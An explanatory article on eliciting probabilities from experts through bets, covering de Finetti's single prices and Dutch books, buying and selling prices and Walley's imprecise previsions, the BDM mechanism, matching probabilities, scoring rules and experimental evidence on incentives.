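# Eliciting probabilities from experts with bets and price spreads

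## Prices, odds and probabilities

Probability elicitation means asking people how likely they think an event is and recording the answer as a number. Risk analysts rely on it when there are too few past cases to estimate a probability by counting them, as with the failure of a new type of dam, the eruption of a quiet volcano or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. They usually ask for a single figure. If an expert answers "20%", they can't tell from the figure alone whether she based it on thirty years of records or picked a number that felt low but plausible.

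Some methods for eliciting probabilities ask what an expert would pay for a bet on an event, what she would want for taking the other side, or both. Others ask for a range and don't mention money. Around 1930, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that a person's degree of belief shows in the bets she will accept.

### The ticket

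The basic object is a *ticket* on an event E, meaning a bet that pays 1 unit if E happens and nothing otherwise. The unit can be a euro or a hundred euros. Let E be "the new bridge opens by 31 December", and suppose an engineer gives it a 20% chance. If she buys a ticket at price x, she gains 1 − x with probability 0.20 and loses x with probability 0.80, so her expected gain is

0.20 × (1 − x) − 0.80 × x = 0.20 − x.

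The expert expects to make money at any price below 0.20 and lose money at any price above it. The most she will pay is therefore 0.20, and anyone who learns that price also learns her probability.

Odds are another way to write a probability. If a bet that pays 1 is priced at 0.20, the buyer risks 0.20 to win 0.80, which a bookmaker writes as 4 to 1 against. A probability p corresponds to odds of (1 − p)/p to 1 against, and odds of k to 1 against correspond to a probability of 1/(k + 1). So 9 to 1 against is 10%, 99 to 1 against is 1%, and even money is 50%.

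All of this assumes that the person cares only about expected money. Someone who dreads losing would pay less than 0.20 for the ticket even if they thought the chance was 20%. Theorists usually avoid this problem by definition. For example, de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, state payoffs in "linear utility", a currency defined so that twice the amount is worth exactly twice as much. Ordinary money comes close to this when the stakes are small enough.

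### One price for both sides

A buying price alone is weak evidence, because the engineer may quote low out of caution or in the hope of a bargain. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, removed the freedom to quote low by requiring the person to name one price at which she will both buy and sell the ticket. A seller receives the price now and must pay 1 unit if E happens. In effect, she names the price and an opponent then decides whether she buys or sells.

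Suppose the engineer's probability is 0.20 but she quotes 0.30. The opponent can make her buy the promise at 0.30, for an expected loss of 0.10. If she quotes 0.12, the opponent can make her sell it at that price, for an expected loss of 0.08. Only by quoting 0.20 does she avoid an expected loss whichever side the opponent takes. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* compares offering someone bets to loading a balance scale. She would rather buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and the price at which her preference switches gives her probability.

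Asking for a single price also exposes contradictions between a person's answers. The questioner can then ask for the price of a ticket on not-E, the event that the bridge does not open by 31 December. Exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so the pair is worth 1 unit for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who prices a ticket on a statement and a ticket on its negation at $0.51 each. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 for a certain $1 and loses two cents whichever statement is true. A set of accepted bets that loses money whatever happens is called a *sure loss* or a Dutch book.

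Under de Finetti's rule, prices that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss. If the engineer quotes 0.40 for E and 0.45 for not-E, she must also sell at those prices, so the opponent can buy both tickets from her for 0.85. One of them will pay, so she hands over 1 unit and loses 0.15. In general, her sure loss on each pair of tickets is the difference between 1 and the sum of her two prices. The result is uncomfortable because she has no reason to refuse either bet on its own. Each has an expected value of zero by her own prices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*), and the loss appears only when the bets are combined.

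If the expert's prices for E and not-E add up to 1, no opponent can use these tickets to guarantee her a loss. Suppose she quotes p for E and 1 − p for not-E, and the opponent chooses how many tickets she buys, a on E and b on not-E, with a negative number meaning a sale. Her net gain is (a − b)(1 − p) if E happens and −(a − b)p if it does not. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, one of these amounts is positive and the other negative, unless a equals b, in which case both are zero.

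The argument extends to the other rules of probability. Suppose she prices an election ticket on the Green candidate at 0.30, on the Blue candidate at 0.20, and on "Green or Blue" at 0.40. The opponent buys the combined ticket from her for 0.40 and sells her the two separate ones for 0.50. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel and she has lost 0.10. To avoid this certain loss, she must price "Green or Blue" at 0.50, the sum of the separate prices. This is the addition rule for events that exclude each other. Bookmakers profit from the same arithmetic. Odds of evens, 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 against the four horses in a race correspond to prices of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. These total 1.05, so a customer who backs every horse in those proportions pays 1.05 to get back 1.

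De Finetti did not think that people have such exact prices in mind. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) traces his view to a 1931 essay in which he compares probability with the quantities of experimental science. A physicist treats a length as having an exact value although every measurement of it is rough. Similarly, de Finetti wrote, "I replace my vague, elusive mood with that of a fictitious agent" who has no trouble grading her beliefs. Later, writing with the American statistician Leonard Savage, he conceded that nobody would accept all the bets the theory requires. The single price is thus an idealisation. Whether it is a good one depends on whether a hesitant person has an exact price that she has not yet worked out, or has none.

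### Two prices

Suppose the engineer has no single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket on the bridge. She would buy at 0.05 and sell at 0.50, but at 0.20 she would rather do neither. De Finetti's rule makes her choose anyway. De Cooman and Zaffalon object that when she has little information, her choice under this rule is arbitrary and doesn't show what she thinks. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed letting her name two prices instead, an idea others later built into a formal theory. Her *buying price*, which traders call the bid and theorists the lower probability, is the most she would pay for a ticket. Her *selling price*, the ask or upper probability, is the least she would accept for taking on the duty to pay out. The *spread* is the selling price minus the buying price. If her buying price for E is 0.10 and her selling price is 0.30, the spread is 0.20,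 and she neither buys nor sells at prices between the two.

There is a second way to get at the same spread, and it never mentions selling. Selling a ticket on E at price s comes to the same thing as buying a ticket on not-E at 1 − s, a result whose proof *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, leaves to the reader as an exercise. With s = 0.30 the cash flows are these:

| Transaction | Cash at the start | Net result if E happens | Net result if E does not happen |
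|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on E at 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Buy a ticket on not-E at 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |

For any s, both transactions leave her with s − 1 if E happens and s if it does not. Only the timing differs, because the seller holds money until the question is settled and the buyer goes without it.

It follows that a person's selling price for E equals 1 minus her buying price for not-E. The engineer who will sell E at 0.30 is a person who will pay up to 0.70 for not-E. Put this into the definition of the spread:

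spread = selling price of E − buying price of E
= 1 − (buying price of E + buying price of not-E).

Her two buying prices, 0.10 and 0.70, add up to 0.80, which falls short of 1 by her spread of 0.20. An interviewer can therefore ask for a buying and a selling price on one event, or for buying prices on the event and its opposite, and should learn the same thing. The two buying prices are *complementary* when they add up to exactly 1. This happens exactly when the spread is zero and the person has de Finetti's single price. The two forms of the question are equivalent in their cash payoffs, but only experiments can show whether real people give matching answers to them.

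Under de Finetti's rule, prices that summed to less than 1 exposed the engineer to a certain loss. Buying prices that sum to less than 1 do not, because they commit her only to buying, whereas a two-sided price of 0.40 also lets the opponent buy from her at 0.40. If her buying prices are 0.10 for the ticket on E and 0.70 for the ticket against it, an opponent can sell her both for 0.80, but she then collects 1. Her low buying prices may make her miss profitable trades. She would decline a ticket on E offered at 0.15, for example, and miss a gain of 0.85 if the bridge opened on time, but she would lose no money.

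If an expert's buying prices for E and not-E sum to more than 1, an opponent can make her lose money for certain. Suppose she would pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if E happens, and 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. An opponent sells her both, and she has paid 1.10 for a certain 1. Buying not-E at 0.70 is equivalent to selling E at 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so she would buy a ticket on E for 0.40 and sell it back for 0.30, which is a negative spread. A sum below 1 may only mean that she is unsure, but a sum above 1 means that she has made a mistake, misunderstood the question, or wants something from the bet besides the money.

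De Finetti and Savage doubted that a gap between buying and selling prices was harmless, and in 1962 they gave an example of the harm, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros. A vendor offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event A happens, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if A does not happen. A buyer with the single probability 0.63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest on not-A. She spends €2,719 and gains €3,581 if A happens and €981 if it does not. A second buyer has a buying price of 0.53 and a selling price of 0.73 for A. Deciding on the tickets one at a time, she buys 53 on A and 27 on not-A for €1,809, and gains €3,491 if A happens and €891 if it does not. She ends up €90 worse off than the first buyer in both cases, so it seems she should have used 0.63, the midpoint of her two prices, as her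 probability.

The €90 comes from twenty tickets that the second buyer did not buy. Ten are on A, at €54 to €63, and ten are on not-A, at €28 to €37. Together they cost €910 and pay €1,000 whatever happens, so a buyer needs no opinion about A to want them. The incoherence is in the vendor's prices, and Vicig and Seidenfeld note that anyone could make a certain €2,450 by buying the fifty cheapest tickets of each kind. They reply that the example wrongly has the second buyer compare each ticket separately with doing nothing. That method does no harm to a person with a single probability, but a person with two prices also has to look at combinations. Once she does, she can buy exactly what the first buyer bought. The reply seems right, but it concedes that two prices describe what a person will do with one ticket when no others are on offer, and are not a complete guide to choosing among bundles.

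### A die with three hidden faces

A single probability leaves out how much the person giving it doesn't know. This is easiest to see when the unknowns can be counted. The policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. She has to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

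Suppose an expert has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Her evidence supports a star coming up to degree 1/6, because she knows of only one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three faces she hasn't seen might also have stars. If she has to give a single probability, she can answer 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces she has seen. All three answers are sensible, but someone who hears only "a third" cannot work out the other two.

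Suppose an expert has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If k of the three hidden faces have stars, the chance of a star is (1 + k)/6, which ranges from 1/6 to 4/6. If she makes only trades that cannot have a negative expected value whatever the hidden faces are, she will pay up to 1/6 for a ticket that pays 1 on "star" and up to 2/6 for the same ticket on "blank". These buying prices add up to 1/2 rather than 1 because three of the six faces are hidden. Her selling price for "star" is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. Someone bolder, or someone who knows a little about how people make dice, could quote a narrower spread. Giving a single probability of 1/3 also requires an assumption, that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. A person who thought each hidden face equally likely to be starred or blank would say 5/12 instead.

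Suppose a second die has all six faces visible, two of them starred. Its owner also gives a probability of 1/3, but she will both buy and sell at that price, and inspecting the die further will not change her estimate. The owner of the first die will change hers after seeing just one more face. If that face has a star, the same reasoning raises her probability from 1/3 to 1/2, with prices of 2/6 and 4/6. If it is blank, her probability falls to 1/4, with prices of 1/6 and 3/6.

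## Recovering a single probability from bets

Eliciting a single number can't distinguish between the owners of the two dice, even if they are paid to bet. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, compare someone who is sure that an event has a 65% chance with someone who thinks the chance is either 60% or 70%, with both equally likely. If both people maximise expected utility, they accept exactly the same bets, because the second person's choices depend only on the average. The protocols below try to recover that average and differ mainly in what can bias the answer.

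### Naming a price

Under de Finetti's rule, the engineer's true probability of 0.20 is her safest quote for the bridge ticket, but it isn't always her best one. If she knows that her opponent will buy at any price below 0.40, she can quote 0.35, sell the ticket, and expect to gain 0.15. Her quote then reflects her guess about the opponent's opinion instead of her own.

In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a mechanism that replaces the opponent with a random number. For tickets it works like this:

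1. The expert names the most she would pay for the ticket.
2. The interviewer draws a price at random between 0 and the ticket's full payout.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than her named price, she buys the ticket at the drawn price. If it is higher, they don't trade.

The price the engineer names determines whether she buys the ticket, but not how much she pays for it. Suppose the ticket pays €100 and she values it at €20. If she names €30, she also buys at draws between €20 and €30, paying more than she thinks the ticket is worth. If she names €10, she misses the draws between €10 and €20, where she would have paid less than she thinks it is worth. Either misstatement changes the outcome one time in ten and costs her €5 on average when it does, so the expected cost is 50 cents.

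Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event occurs. A person who assigns the event probability p and names a price b for the ticket expects to gain pb − b²/2. This expected gain is largest when b = p, and naming any other price reduces it by (b − p)²/2.

People often fail to see that answering honestly is in their interest. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, writes that experimenters find the mechanism confusing to explain and so distrust it. He recommends presenting it as a long list of plain choices, such as a cheeseburger or one cent, a cheeseburger or two cents, and so on up to $20.00. The participant says where she would switch to the money, and the experimenter draws one of the 2,000 rows and gives her what she chose in that row. Lying about a row could only leave her with the option she likes less.

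Even an expert who understands the rules may name a price that differs from her probability. Based on earlier experiments, Andersen and colleagues describe a typical American student by the utility function u(y) = y^0.43/0.43, under which €100 is worth only 2.7 times as much as €10. An engineer with this function and €100 in her pocket would name about €16.50 for the €100 ticket, although its expected payout by her own probability is €20.

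Small probabilities bring a different problem, because many people act as if rare events were more likely than they believe them to be. One popular formula gives a probability p the weight

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ below 1 means that small chances weigh too much. With γ = 0.7, the value Andersen and colleagues use as an illustration, a 1% chance weighs 3.8%. A person who weighs chances in this way and is otherwise neutral about risk would pay €3.80 for a ticket she thinks is worth €1. Anyone who read her price as a probability would conclude that she thought the event almost four times as likely as she does.

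### Matching probabilities

Both problems come from comparing a gamble with a sum of money, and comparing it with another gamble avoids them. The engineer chooses between €20 if the bridge opens on time and €20 with a known chance, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls when she knows how many are red. The known chance at which she has no preference between the two is her *matching probability*.

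An interviewer can find it by bisection, halving the remaining range with each question. Suppose the engineer's probability is 20%:

| Question | Known chance of €20 | Her choice | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | the bag | 0–50% |
| 2 | 25% | the bag | 0–25% |
| 3 | 12% | the bridge | 12–25% |
| 4 | 18% | the bridge | 18–25% |
| 5 | 21% | the bag | 18–21% |
| 6 | 19% | the bridge | 19–21% |

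After six choices the interviewer can record 20%, give or take a point. The engineer never had to produce a number.

Her utility for money doesn't affect the matching probability because both gambles pay either €20 or nothing. The bet on the bridge is worth p × u(20) + (1 − p) × u(0) to her, and a bag with a chance m is worth m × u(20) + (1 − m) × u(0). These are equal only when m = p, however much she dislikes risk. Distorted weights don't matter either if she distorts the chances of the bridge and the red ball in the same way. But if she dislikes unknown chances as such, she prefers the bag even when it offers somewhat less than 20%, and her matching probability is too low.

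With bisection, an expert can gain by lying if the interviewer pays out on one of the six questions she was asked. An engineer who answers honestly has a 26% chance of winning the €20, averaged over the six questions. If she instead lies on the first question and picks the bridge over the 50% bag, the interviewer concludes that her probability is above 50% and offers her bags at 75%, 62%, 56%, 53% and 51%. She takes them all, and her average chance of the prize rises to 53%. To prevent this, the interviewer should draw one of the 100 possible bags in advance and pay according to the choice that her final range implies for that bag. Her answers then don't affect which bags are on offer.

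Healy argues that, with the full list, an expert will answer honestly as long as she avoids gambles that are worse in some cases and better in none. This is a weaker demand than maximising expected utility. If she lies about one row, she gets something she likes less on that row and the same thing on the other 99. Healy also reports two experiments on how to present the choices. Holt and Smith (2016) asked people to update a probability after seeing a signal, and answers came closest to the mathematically correct ones when participants saw the method as a list. Brown and Healy (2018) found that people did not answer truthfully when all the rows of a list appeared on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the order was random. Healy still recommends the list, since asking 100 separate questions is rarely practical.

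A matching probability can also differ from the expert's belief when she has a stake in the event. Suppose the engineer believes the bridge has a 20% chance of opening on time, and she will receive a large bonus if it does, so that an extra €20 would then mean half as much to her. The ticket is worth 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 to her, in units of what €20 means without the bonus. A bag with chance m is worth m × (0.2 × ½ + 0.8) = 0.9m, because the red ball may come up with or without the bonus. She is indifferent at m ≈ 0.11, so her honest choices suggest a belief of 11% instead of 20%.

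People also like to bet on themselves. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) measured this effect by using two methods to elicit participants' probabilities of having scored in the top half on a task. In the usual matching method, participants chose between betting on their own performance and betting on a random draw. In the new method, they chose between betting on their performance in one task and betting on their performance in another, so they bet on themselves either way. The usual method produced probabilities 18% higher than the new one. Under the new method, the average participant gave herself a 54% chance of being in the top half, close to the 50% that a group without illusions would average. Benoît and colleagues attribute at least 68% of apparent overconfidence to motives other than money. In a second experiment, they found that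 people liked betting that they had done well and disliked betting that they had done badly. An engineer who is building the bridge herself may have the same bias, and asking her to bet on the delay would not remove it.

Benoît and colleagues trace the matching method to Cedric Smith's 1961 work. Like every other payment scheme in this section, it works only if someone can establish whether the event happened. Healy knows of no strictly truthful mechanism for events that nobody can check.

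### The quadratic scoring rule

Instead of offering bets one at a time, an interviewer can ask for a probability and announce a formula that turns the answer and the outcome into a payment. Such a formula is a *scoring rule*, and it is *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected payment. The oldest, published by Brier in 1950, is the quadratic rule. A person who reports q receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not.

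If her true probability is p, her expected payment is

G(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²].

The derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q). It is positive when her report is below p and negative when it is above, so her best report is q = p. Multiplying out gives G(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², so a false report reduces her expected payment by the square of the error. With a top payment of €100, the engineer expects €84 if she reports her true 20%. Reporting 30% reduces that by €1, and reporting 21% reduces it by only one cent.

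This formula is also a menu of bets, and reporting a probability means choosing one of them. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides from 2026, builds the menu up from an idea that Savage published in 1971. A small menu might have three items: €100 if the bridge opens, €100 if it doesn't, and €75 either way. A person who cares only about expected money bets on the bridge opening if her probability is above 75%, bets against it if her probability is below 25%, and takes the €75 in between. A fourth bet pays €51 if the bridge opens and €91 if it doesn't, and a fifth reverses those payments. The engineer values the fourth bet at €83, against €80 for the €100 bet on a delay, so she switches to it. These five bets match the quadratic rule's payments for reports of 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. Adding a bet for every other percentage completes the rule.

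The menu also shows how risk aversion affects choices. If the engineer has the student's utility function from the price example, applied to the payments alone, and is offered the three-item menu again, she now takes the certain €75 whenever her probability is between 12% and 88%. At 20%, she chooses it over a bet that pays €80 on average.

The full menu weakens the pull towards the safe middle but doesn't remove it. An honest report of 20% would pay her €36 if the bridge opens and €96 if it doesn't, a gap of €60. Reporting 27% changes the payments to €46.71 and €92.71. This costs her 49 cents in expected money but narrows the gap to €46, and 27% is the best report for someone with her utility function. Andersen and colleagues work out the same case for a person who believes 60% and find that she reports 57.3%. The drift is largest for rare events, relative to the probability itself. With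 the same utility function, a person who believes 5% reports 11%, and one who believes 1% reports 4%.

### Paying in chances of a prize

One remedy is to keep the stakes small enough that nobody minds the risk. Another is to estimate each person's risk aversion separately and correct for it. Savage also suggested paying people in chances of winning a prize instead of money. Under the *binarized* quadratic rule, which Hossain and Okui studied in 2013, the score is a percentage chance of winning a fixed prize, say €20. If the engineer reports 20%, she has a 36% chance of the prize if the bridge opens and a 96% chance if it doesn't.

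She can now end up with only €20 or nothing. If we set the utility of €20 at 1 and of nothing at 0, her expected utility equals her overall chance of winning, so the curvature of her utility function between the two amounts doesn't matter. This chance is G(q), the same expression as before, so a risk-averse engineer maximises it by reporting exactly 20%.

The calculation assumes that she multiplies her own probability for the bridge by the stated chances of the prize and treats the product as a single chance. Healy notes that experiments have mostly found that people don't combine chances this way, although Hossain and Okui's participants did better with the binarized rule than with the ordinary one. The method of matching probabilities doesn't need this assumption. A list of 100 bags gives the engineer an average chance of winning equal to half of G(q) plus half of p, and her report doesn't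 affect the p term. The two methods therefore favour the same report, but the list uses simple comparisons and its incentives are half as strong.

The payments themselves may also mislead people who look at them closely. Suppose someone who believes an event has a 5% probability considers reporting 25%. Her chance of winning the prize would rise from 9.75% to 43.75% if the event happens, and fall from 99.75% to 93.75% if it doesn't. Reporting 25% would lower her overall chance of winning by 4 points, because she expects the 34-point gain only one time in twenty and the 6-point loss the rest of the time. She may still find it attractive if she compares the gain with the loss and ignores how likely each is.

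### Nine bookmakers

Andersen and colleagues wanted a task that felt more like ordinary betting. Their participants faced nine bookmakers, who each priced a ticket on the event differently, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At a price of 0.3, a winning $1 bet returned $3.33 if it was on the event and $1.43 if it was against it. Participants had to bet $1 for or against the event with every bookmaker. Someone who thinks the event has a 75% chance and cares only about expected money bets on it at prices from 0.1 to 0.7 and against it at 0.8 and 0.9. If we see her switch sides there, we can infer that her probability is between 0.7 and 0.8.

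The researchers recruited 25 students at the University of Central Florida in mid-2006, gave each of them $10 to stake with each bookmaker and told them that one bet would count for real. The students bet on whether Donald Rumsfeld would resign as US defence secretary by the end of the year, whether Tiger Woods would win the next US Open and whether Brazil would win the football World Cup. They also bet on whether Madrid was the capital of Portugal, and almost all of them were sure that it wasn't. For the other three questions, the switching points, taken at face value, gave average probabilities of 54%, 50% and 46%.

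There is good reason not to take them at face value. Forced betting distorts a risk-averse person's answers in the opposite direction from the quadratic rule. Suppose the engineer has to put €10 on or against her bridge with the bookmaker whose price is 0.1. Backing the bridge returns €100 with a 20% chance, and betting against it returns €11.11 with an 80% chance. The first bet is worth €20 on average and the second €8.89, yet with the student's utility function she prefers the second, because she will probably win something. She bets against the bridge with all nine bookmakers. In general, a person with this function switches at the price h where

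p × (1/h)^0.43 = (1 − p) × (1/(1 − h))^0.43.

The table compares the two distortions. Andersen and colleagues report the 57% and 93% figures, and the other entries follow from the same utility function.

| True belief | Report under the quadratic rule | Price at which a forced bettor switches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0.001 |
| 20% | 27% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.72 |
| 75% | 69% | 0.93 |

Under the quadratic rule, a cautious person can choose safer items on the menu, which makes her look less certain than she is. A forced bettor has no safe option, so caution leads her to pick the side more likely to win, which makes her look more certain than she is. These figures assume that she judges the payout on its own. Both distortions would shrink if she thought of it as a small addition to her savings. Because the grid is coarse, the interviewer also can't distinguish between people who believe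 the event has a probability anywhere from 73% to 100%. With this utility function, they all back the event with all nine bookmakers.

To correct for risk attitudes, Andersen and colleagues also had each student make 60 choices between lotteries with known chances, then estimated beliefs and risk attitudes together. Most of these students liked risk, which makes someone who has to bet look less certain than she is, and the corrected beliefs had a very different distribution from the raw ones. The researchers call the inferred beliefs fragile. Their model also let every belief and risk attitude vary with eight personal characteristics, which is a lot to estimate from 25 people. The study provides strong evidence that raw betting odds need correcting, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows how to correct them properly.

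### Whether payment improves the answers

Designing incentives carefully is worthwhile only if people respond to them. Healy's slides, drawing on a 2014 survey by Schotter and Trevino, summarise several experiments that tested this, with mixed results. Offerman and Sonnemans (2004) found that the quadratic rule did no better than a flat fee. Armantier and Treich (2013) found that reports varied more when payment didn't depend on them, but that reports with payment at stake were flattened, as risk aversion predicts. Payment may therefore make people more careful but also bias their reports.

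Explaining the payments in detail could make misreporting worse. Healy reports that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that participants misreported even easy probabilities under the binarized rule, and that their answers drifted towards the middle. Healy and Kagel tried to find out whether people do this on purpose. They had pairs of participants agree on an answer through a chat window, and checked the chats for discussion of deliberate misreporting. Of 307 participants, 122 used the list of choices, 122 used the binarized rule, and 63 saw no details of how their answers determined the payment.

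When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 92% of people answering alone with the list gave the correct 60%, as did 97% with the binarized rule and 92% without details. When the chance was even, 92%, 85% and 94% answered correctly, respectively. The group without details did as well as the others on easy questions and worst on hard ones. People rarely shaded their answers deliberately, although ten pairs with the binarized rule experimented with the on-screen payment calculator, compared with one pair with the list. Pairs experimented mostly when they had little idea of the answer. One pair, asked about other students' knowledge of the capital of Australia, had been leaning towards 90 or 95 but submitted 100 after noticing that it produced the highest chance on the screen.

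A follow-up with about 500 American adults online also failed to reproduce the misreporting. Healy points out that it was not an exact replication. The earlier participants set their answers with a slider, which is less precise than typing a number, and the two studies used different calculators and payment scales. Such interface details may explain the conflicting results.

Healy then tried a rule that rewards dishonesty. It gives a person who reports q a chance q of the prize if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, so anyone who believes the event is more than 50% likely does best to report 100%. In preliminary results from more than 30 participants, only one person mentioned this in the chat, and her partner dismissed it. People answering alone reported 0 or 100 slightly more often than usual, but pairs did not. Most participants seem to have answered the question and paid little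 attention to the formula. Healy prefers to explain the payment rule once, in the instructions, and leave it off the screen where people give their answers.

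## Asking for a buying price and a selling price

The methods above produce a single number because the expert must take one side of every bet. If the interviewer asks for a buying price and a selling price instead, the expert can decline both sides, as the engineer does at any price between 0.10 and 0.30.

Cedric Smith, who proposed the two prices in 1961, didn't mean them to replace ordinary probability. His summary describes "medial personal probabilities" that obey the classical laws but have no exact values, only intervals that contain them. De Finetti and Savage thought such intervals showed only that someone had not finished measuring. Vicig and Seidenfeld quote their comparison with a triangle of which we know only the longest and shortest sides. We can only put limits on its area, but the triangle still has a definite area. The statistician Peter Walley disagreed, and his 1991 book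 *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a full theory of the two prices that doesn't assume an exact probability underlies them.

### Walley's conditions

Walley's theory covers any *gamble*, meaning a bet with a stated gain or loss for each possible outcome. The *lower prevision* of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which she would sell it. For a ticket, these are simply her buying and selling prices. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives three conditions that make a person's lower previsions *coherent*. Writing L(f) for the most she would pay for a gamble f, they are:

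- L(f) is at least the worst payoff of f.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).
- L(λf) = λL(f) for any positive number λ.

In the second condition, Walley departs from de Finetti, who required the two sides to be equal. The die with three hidden faces shows why a cautious person needs the inequality. Its owner would pay 1/6 for a ticket on "star" and 2/6 for a ticket on "blank", but she would pay 1 for the pair, because one of them must win. Under the third condition, she would pay a thousand times as much for a thousand tickets as for one, which is plausible only for small stakes. Selling prices need no separate conditions, because selling a gamble is the same as buying its negative.

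### Checking three pairs of prices

Suppose an interviewer asks an analyst how fast battery prices will fall over the next five years. The interviewer has defined "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" by numerical limits, so that exactly one of them will happen. The analyst gives these prices:

| Outcome | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rapid | 0.1 | 0.6 |

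The interviewer should first check whether an opponent could inflict a sure loss on the expert. The opponent would lose money by selling her all three tickets, because she would pay 0.6 and collect 1, or by buying all three from her, because the opponent would pay 1.7 to collect 1. The interviewer can rule out every other combination by finding one set of probabilities that adds up to 1, with each probability between her buying and selling prices for that ticket. One such set is 0.35 for slow, 0.40 for moderate and 0.25 for rapid.

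One set of probabilities that fits the prices is enough to show that no combination of the analyst's trades loses money in all three outcomes. Someone who held those probabilities would expect to break even or better on every trade the analyst has agreed to, and therefore on any combination of those trades. A combination that lost money in all three outcomes would have a negative expected value under any probabilities, so no such combination exists. Conversely, if no probabilities fit, some combination loses money in every outcome. If the analyst's buying prices were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, no probabilities could fit, and an opponent could sell her all three tickets for 1.1, which is more than they would pay out.

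Her prices avoid a sure loss, but they still don't fit together. Consider what happens if she buys the tickets on "slow" and "moderate" at the prices she has named:

| Trade | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "slow" at 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Buy "moderate" at 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Both purchases together | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sell "rapid" at 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

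The two purchases together have the same result as selling "rapid" at 0.5, so she is already willing to sell at that price, although she asked for 0.6. Nobody can use this to take money from her for certain. But she would refuse to sell a ticket on "rapid" for 0.55, while accepting a pair of bets that leaves her 0.05 worse off in every outcome than that sale would. Coherence therefore lowers her selling price for "rapid" to 0.5.

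In general, the selling price for one outcome can't exceed 1 minus the sum of the buying prices for the others. This limit is 1 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6 for "slow" and 1 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7 for "moderate". She named lower selling prices for both, so they don't change. A buying price can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the other selling prices. Here those limits are all zero or negative, so her buying prices don't change either. Theorists use the term *natural extension* for everything that a person's stated bets imply.

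An interviewer shouldn't just replace her 0.6 with 0.5. She may have set the 0.6 carelessly, or she may have been willing to buy either ticket but not both, because she would lose 0.5 on the pair if the fall were rapid. In the second case, her buying prices need correcting instead. Lowering them to 0.15 and 0.25 would make her original 0.6 coherent.

Further questions can narrow the gap between the prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* states that when A and B exclude each other, the buying price for "A or B" may be higher than the sum of their separate buying prices, but not lower. If the analyst says she would pay 0.7 for a ticket on "slow or moderate", she is coherent, and her selling price for "rapid" falls to 0.3. She may know that a rapid fall is unlikely without knowing how to divide the remaining probability between "slow" and "moderate".

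Even a full list of ticket prices can miss part of what someone believes. Wheeler imagines tossing a soup can that may land upright, on its side or upside down. Two people name the same buying and selling prices for tickets on each outcome: 0.15 and 0.50 for upright, 0.25 and 0.60 for the side, and 0.15 and 0.50 for upside down. They then price a gamble that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands upside down. One would sell it for no less than 0.45, while the other would accept 0.35. The second person has ruled out some combinations of probabilities that the first considers possible, such as a 60% chance of the side together with a 15% chance of upside down. An interviewer can detect this difference only by offering gambles other than tickets.

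### Betting on the World Cup

In 1982 Walley asked 17 academics for lower and upper probabilities on the matches of that year's football World Cup, using pen and paper. Quaeghebeur, Wesseling and colleagues extended the idea at the 2014 tournament by asking people directly which gambles they would accept (*The CWI World Cup Competition*, 2017).

Their website showed a field of dots for each match. Each dot represented a gamble on a win, a draw or a loss, and no gamble could lose more than 1 unit. Moving the pointer over a dot showed the participant what she would gain or lose in each outcome. She clicked the gambles she found acceptable. After each click, the program worked out the natural extension and marked the other gambles she had now implicitly accepted, and those she could no longer accept without exposing herself to a sure loss.

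An algorithm then looked for bets between the participants. It assigned them gambles they had accepted and that added up to zero, so one person's gains were other people's losses. To make the bet fair, it required that everyone in it would have paid the same price for the gamble they received, and it maximized the total of those prices. Participants staked about a euro per match and promised to pay their losses to the Red Cross, although the researchers couldn't enforce this.

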